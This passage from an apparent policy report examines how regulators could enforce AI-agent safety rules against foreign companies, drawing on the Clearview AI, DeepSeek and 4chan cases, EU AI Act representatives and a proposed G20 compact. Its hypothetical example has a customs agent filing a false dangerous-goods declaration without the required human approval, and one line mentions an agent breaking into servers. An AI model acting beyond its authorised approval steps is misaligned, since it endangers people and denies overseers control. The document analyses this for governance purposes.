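A presumption imposes no burden until there is a dispute, which makes it attractive for low-risk tasks. For dangerous goods, it comes too late to help an investigator who needs to know within hours which other containers D's agent has mislabelled. A duty to keep the record, backed by a presumption if the record is missing, would work better for those goods.

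### What a complete trace would settle

Suppose every company in the shipping example kept an honest record and handed it over. The main disputes of fact would disappear, and most of the legal ones would remain:

| Fact | Where the answer would be | What the law would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Who filed the declaration | D's log and the customs receipt | Whether the filing also counts as B's or A's act |
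| What B's orchestrator told D | The handoff message | Whether it set the "manner or timing" of the filing |
| Whether anyone approved it | The approval entries, or their absence from every log | Which company had to obtain approval |
| How the category became wrong | A's description, B's message and D's form, side by side | Whether the rule requires fault |
| Which regions ran C's model | The cloud provider's logs | Whether the location of a model matters |
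| Where the paperwork went | B's delivery record | Whether the benefit, the filing or the danger fixes the place |

Some important facts are not in any trace. B's defence under a failure-to-prevent rule would depend on how it vetted customs agents before this task began, and proving inducement would depend on what its managers knew and intended. A regulator would look for those facts in design documents, test results, emails and interviews with staff. D's part of the trace would be in Singapore, controlled by a company in India, so an inspector in Japan could read it only if D handed it over or another government helped.

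## Enforcing against an actor in another country

Suppose Japan obtains D's log, shows that D's customs agent filed the false declaration without approval, and fines D. D's staff and bank accounts are in India, and its server is in Singapore. Japan may have the right to make the rule, but its officers can't force D to pay, so D could ignore the fine. European data protection authorities and the British media regulator, Ofcom, have dealt with foreign companies that did roughly that.

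### Clearview AI and its unpaid fines

Clearview AI, an American company, copies photographs of faces from the public internet and sells searches of the collection to police forces and security agencies. A client uploads a picture and gets back similar faces with links to the pages they came from. Most people in the database have never dealt with Clearview.

The GDPR covers a company outside the EU if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the Union. Greece's regulator relied on this rule in July 2022 when it fined Clearview €20 million, although the company offered no services there, according to PPC Land. Italy had fined it the same amount in March, and France also fined it that year. In 2024 the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million and issued four orders that carry further penalties for non-compliance, according to the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes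 a fine on Clearview*. The Austrian privacy group noyb puts the total at roughly €100 million and notes that Clearview didn't challenge any of the EU decisions.

Clearview answered that it had no office or customers in the EU and so was not subject to the GDPR. Its former chief executive also said it could not delete French residents' data, because a photograph doesn't show whether somebody is French.

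Clearview had paid nothing toward its European fines by April 2025, according to *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon. Greece had tried to deliver its decision through its consulate in New York, but nobody collected it. Italy's state lawyers recommended hiring an American law firm. Greece's tax authority, which would normally collect the money, said it can do little about a company with no business in Europe unless Greece and the company's home country have agreed to enforce each other's penalties. Greek officials had chosen the maximum fine for its symbolic weight, and one told Solomon, "We don't expect to get the payment."

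Regulators have therefore turned to people they can reach. The Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could face large penalties for using Clearview, and it has investigated whether the company's directors are personally liable. Sweden's regulator had already fined the Swedish police in 2021 for using the service. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, where some data protection violations are crimes. If prosecutors take up the complaint, Clearview's managers could risk arrest when they travel to Europe.

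### When the supplier's clients do the monitoring

Clearview appealed only the British fine, £7,552,800 in May 2022. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Information Commissioner had no jurisdiction over the company. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025 in *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

Clearview argued that its clients alone were responsible for what they did with the search results, and that it took no part in their monitoring, had no control over it and didn't know about it. The judges rejected this argument. They held that automatically collecting, sorting and storing data for later profiling can itself be monitoring, even if no human is watching, and that the words "related to" extend the law to a supplier whose clients do the monitoring. The regulator therefore did not have to show that the clients' acts counted as Clearview's, which a patent owner would have to show.

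Clearview also relied on its close relationship with its clients, arguing that its searches were so bound up with their police work that regulating it would indirectly regulate foreign governments. The judges saw two separate tasks, even though neither party could get the result alone. The client uploads a picture, and Clearview then runs the search and produces the report.

The handover from B to D in the shipping example works in much the same way. If a safety rule covered any service "related to" an unapproved filing, a regulator could reach B without proving direction or control. But C's model and the cloud company's servers are also related to the filing, so a legislature would have to limit the phrase.

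The tribunal sent the case back for a decision on whether Clearview had broken the law. *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), a notice from the British regulator, the ICO, says Clearview received permission to appeal in December 2025. The Court of Appeal heard the case from October 19 to 21, 2026, and no judgment appears to have followed by early December. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Privacy International, a charity supporting the regulator, argues the appeal must fail if Clearview itself monitors people. If the regulator wins, it will still have to collect from a company that had no corporate presence in Britain when it was fined.

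### DeepSeek in Italy

In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot about their use of personal data, including where they stored it. They replied that they didn't operate in Italy, had removed the app from the app stores and were not subject to the GDPR, according to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*. The Garante found that the evidence contradicted their reply.

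On January 30, the Garante ordered the companies to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. Its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) applies based on where those people are, regardless of where the servers are. A company that operates worldwide can comply with such an order by blocking users in the country that issued it.

The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores by the day of the order, so the order did not cause its disappearance. Madhyamam reported that the web version stayed online and that people who had already downloaded the app said it still worked. The Garante told Il Sole 24 Ore that it had no power to make network operators block the service, although Italian law provides such powers against illegal betting and copyright infringement. The Garante wanted help from Agcom, the communications regulator, or a new law.

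DeepSeek later cooperated with a different Italian regulator, the competition authority, which investigated whether the company warned users clearly enough that its answers could be wrong. The authority closed the case around the start of 2026 after DeepSeek promised better warnings. This was a much smaller concession than accepting that all of European data law applies.

### Ofcom and 4chan

Britain's Online Safety Act covers foreign services with links to the United Kingdom, such as a significant number of British users. The regulator, Ofcom, applied it to 4chan, an American forum where users post anonymously. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* looked at illegal content, age checks and a failure to answer a request for information. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its requests. In March 2026 it fined 4chan a further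 £520,000, including £450,000 for failing to keep children away from pornography. It also threatened additional penalties of £500 a day if 4chan did not introduce age checks by April 2.

4chan has refused to pay Ofcom's fines, according to Help Net Security's *4chan shrugs off UK regulator, refuses to pay £520,000 in fines*. Sky News' *4chan website fined by Ofcom for failing to protect children* (2026) reports that 4chan had already sued Ofcom in the United States in August 2025, accusing it of censorship. RPC's *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act* (2026), a law firm's note from June, says the Act doesn't require a platform to restrict what users in other countries see. This weakens the censorship complaint, though 4chan would still have to build age checks for British users, which it doesn't want to do.

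Other companies responded differently. By October 2025, Ofcom had opened 21 investigations into the providers of 69 sites and apps. It reported that some file-sharing services had changed their practices and that other sites had restricted access from Britain (Ofcom, 2025). Nearly 80% of the 100 most popular pornography sites in Britain now have age checks, according to SCL's *Ofcom fines 4chan £450,000 for not protecting children* (2026). Ofcom isn't responsible for all of that, but many of those sites are foreign, and they complied without anyone seizing their assets.

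### A compulsory representative

A jurisdiction can make foreign companies easier to reach by requiring them to appoint a representative inside its territory. The EU AI Act requires this of foreign providers of high-risk systems before they sell in the Union (Article 22), and of foreign providers of general-purpose models (Article 54). The representative keeps the technical documents, answers the authorities' requests and cooperates with them. If it believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the authorities why. Article 54 has applied since August 2025, and Article 22 will apply along with the other high-risk rules.

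A representative solves the problem of the New York consulate, because officials have an address in the Union where somebody must accept their letters. The fine may still go unpaid, because the representative is responsible for its own duties under the Act and doesn't guarantee the provider's penalties. A legislature could change that by requiring a deposit or insurance, but a small supplier such as D would then find it much harder to get a representative.

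The duty to appoint a representative also depends on the company's willingness to comply. The GDPR has a similar duty, and the Dutch regulator listed Clearview's failure to appoint a representative among its violations. A regulator can treat a missing representative as an early sign that a company doesn't intend to cooperate, and tell local customers not to buy from it.

### Orders to app stores, payment firms and network operators

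If a foreign company won't act, a regulator can give orders to the local companies it relies on. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can ask a court to make payment firms and advertisers stop dealing with a service, or to make internet providers block it. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner took a milder approach with DeepSeek, reporting its app to Apple and Google as illegal content. EU platform law required them to review the report.

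These orders are powerful because the intermediary has assets in the country and little reason to risk them for somebody else's product. But many unrelated services share one cloud address, so blocking one can also block the others. In October 2024 Italy's anti-piracy system briefly cut off Google Drive. Users can get round a block with a VPN, and an order to an app store has no effect on an app people have already installed, as Italy found.

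Agents weaken app stores in particular as a control point. B's orchestrator found D through a card published on the web, not through a store. The nearest equivalent would be a marketplace or registry of agents, if companies come to rely on one.

### Cloud companies that know their customers

Governments could require companies that rent out computing power to check who their customers are, as banks must. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report some large AI training runs. The aim was mainly national security, but the records would also help a safety regulator that has traced an agent to a rented server and needs to know who rented it.

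The host would have its customer's name and payment record but would not know that the customer's agent filed customs forms. A customer could also rent through a reseller. A foreign regulator would not automatically get the host's records. The CLOUD Act helps American authorities obtain records from providers within their reach, and it was written for criminal investigations. Japan's customs officers would still have to ask Singapore for the records.

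The duty doesn't help with actors who use their own computers. Suppose D downloads an open-weight model and runs its customs agent on a computer in its office. No cloud company can identify D or switch the agent off, no supplier can withdraw the model, and no app store is involved. Article 54 wouldn't help much either, because it exempts many open-source models.

### Help from the regulator next door

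A regulator can also ask its counterpart in the company's home country to act. Solomon reports that France's data authority contacted the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about Clearview, though the outcome depends on the FTC's powers and willingness. American law lets the FTC investigate on behalf of a foreign agency if the conduct resembles something US consumer law forbids, but scraping public photographs may not meet that condition.

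Securities regulators have gone further with a standing agreement, in place since 2002, whose members obtain bank and trading records for one another. An inspector therefore doesn't have to negotiate each request from scratch. The agreement covers evidence but not the collection of fines, and evidence is what Japan lacks when D's log is in Singapore.

Cooperation of this kind works best when both countries forbid the same thing. If India has no rule on human approval of customs filings, an Indian agency may have no legal power to question D about one, even if the two governments are on good terms.

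### Whom the tools would reach in the shipping example

The answer depends on which government made the rule, since each tool binds only people within that government's reach.

| Tool | If the EU made the rule | If Japan made the rule | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory representative | B, which sells to A, and C if it supplies its model in the EU | D, if Japan required one of anyone who files | A company that ignores the duty |
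| Orders to intermediaries | Firms in the EU that handle A's payments to B, and B's host in Ireland | The customs system, the carrier and the importer | Payments from B to D, which pass through neither territory |
| Cloud customer checks | B's host in Ireland | None, unless Singapore shares D's details | A model on D's own hardware |
| Help from other regulators | American agencies for B, Indian ones for D | The same, plus Singapore for the server | Conduct that the other country allows |

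Japan's best options are to act through its customs system, the shipping line and the importer instead of pursuing D. The customs system can reject any declaration without proof of approval and bar D's software after the first false one. The shipping line needs access to Japanese ports, so Japan can require it to refuse dangerous cargo whose papers lack that proof. The importer is in Japan and wants the goods. The shipping line and the importer filed nothing, but both have something to lose in Japan. A false proof of approval would still defeat this arrangement unless somebody checked it.

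Although B has an American address, its paying customer in France and servers in Ireland make it easier to enforce an EU rule against it. A regulator that can't collect a fine in the United States could still order the Irish host to stop running the orchestrator, but B could then move the orchestrator to another country within days.

### Should a rule claim conduct that nobody can punish?

Clearview's lawyers argued before the Upper Tribunal that courts presume Parliament doesn't mean to assert authority over foreigners outside the UK, because doing so is usually both objectionable and futile. They cited Lord Rodger's speech in *Al-Skeini* (2007), a case about British soldiers in Iraq. The judges accepted the principle but found that it didn't help Clearview, because the GDPR expressly applies abroad.

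That settles how a court should read such a law but not whether a legislature should pass one. The practical argument against passing one is that it binds only those who choose to obey. A careless foreign supplier can ignore the regulator's letter and undercut a careful one that pays for approval steps, a representative and lawyers. Fines that publicly go unpaid may also lead other companies to think they can ignore the regulator. The government also loses some standing to object when another country makes similar claims on its own firms.

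The counterargument is that large firms would rather comply than lose a market. Solomon's experts said European regulators had succeeded against Google, Amazon and Meta, which have offices in the EU. Age checks on pornography sites suggest that the threat of losing a market also works on companies with fewer assets to seize. A developer selling AI services to European businesses has far more to lose than 4chan did.

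Control over market access gives a regulator leverage only if the company needs the market to do what the rule forbids. Clearview needed European photographs but not European customers, so exclusion from the market did it little harm. An AI agent that breaks into a company's servers doesn't need market access either. D, however, can't sell Japanese customs filings if Japan's system won't accept them, so Japan can discipline it quite easily even though it is a small supplier with no assets there.

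Being unable to enforce a safety rule abroad is a weak reason to exclude foreign conduct from it, but the rule shouldn't rely on fines. A finding that Clearview acts illegally let the Dutch authority warn the company's potential customers, and it gives prosecutors a starting point. If Clearview later opens a European office, the decisions against it will already be in place. A legislature that regulates foreign conduct should name, in the same law, the local party that must refuse the product if the foreign party doesn't comply.

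### What international law could add

International law deals mainly with states, so it can't fine D. According to Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, it arguably requires states to take care that AI agents developed or deployed on their territory don't cause harm abroad, including to private companies and individuals. There is a precedent in the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941. The tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a privately owned smelter that damaged land in the United States.

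Canada had agreed to that arbitration, and the fumes came from a single smelter over many years. A single false declaration is a much weaker basis for a complaint. Japan would have to argue that India or Singapore failed to take reasonable care, and a government that had never heard of D could answer that it had no reason to act. The complaint would be serious if Japan reported D's agent to Singapore and Singapore did nothing while the agent filed another fifty declarations. Even then, no central body enforces the duty, and accountability depends on states and their own legal systems, as the Just Security article acknowledges.

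### The Manchester Compact

On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Britain chairs the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027 and wants it to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
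- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The UK's AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

None of the four guardrails covers which country may act against a foreign company or who collects the fine. They would mainly help enforcement indirectly. If India, Japan and the United States all required a way for people to step in, an Indian agency asked to investigate D would be enforcing its own rule, which would remove the largest obstacle to cooperation. Quick incident reports would help Japan learn about a faulty customs agent from the country where somebody first noticed it. The guardrail on independent checks is harder to put into practice. The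 Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the Institute itself said current safety methods have "significant limitations".

International agreement is far from certain. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico story, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable as obstacles. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain plans to seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI legislation. Slow negotiations would therefore delay the domestic rules that a British regulator could enforce against companies within its reach.

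G20 agreements are normally political commitments, which a government can break without breaching a treaty. France, the United States, India and Japan all belong to the G20, so a compact would cover the homes of A, B and D and the country where the cargo lands. Singapore, which hosts the server that filed the declaration, is not a member.
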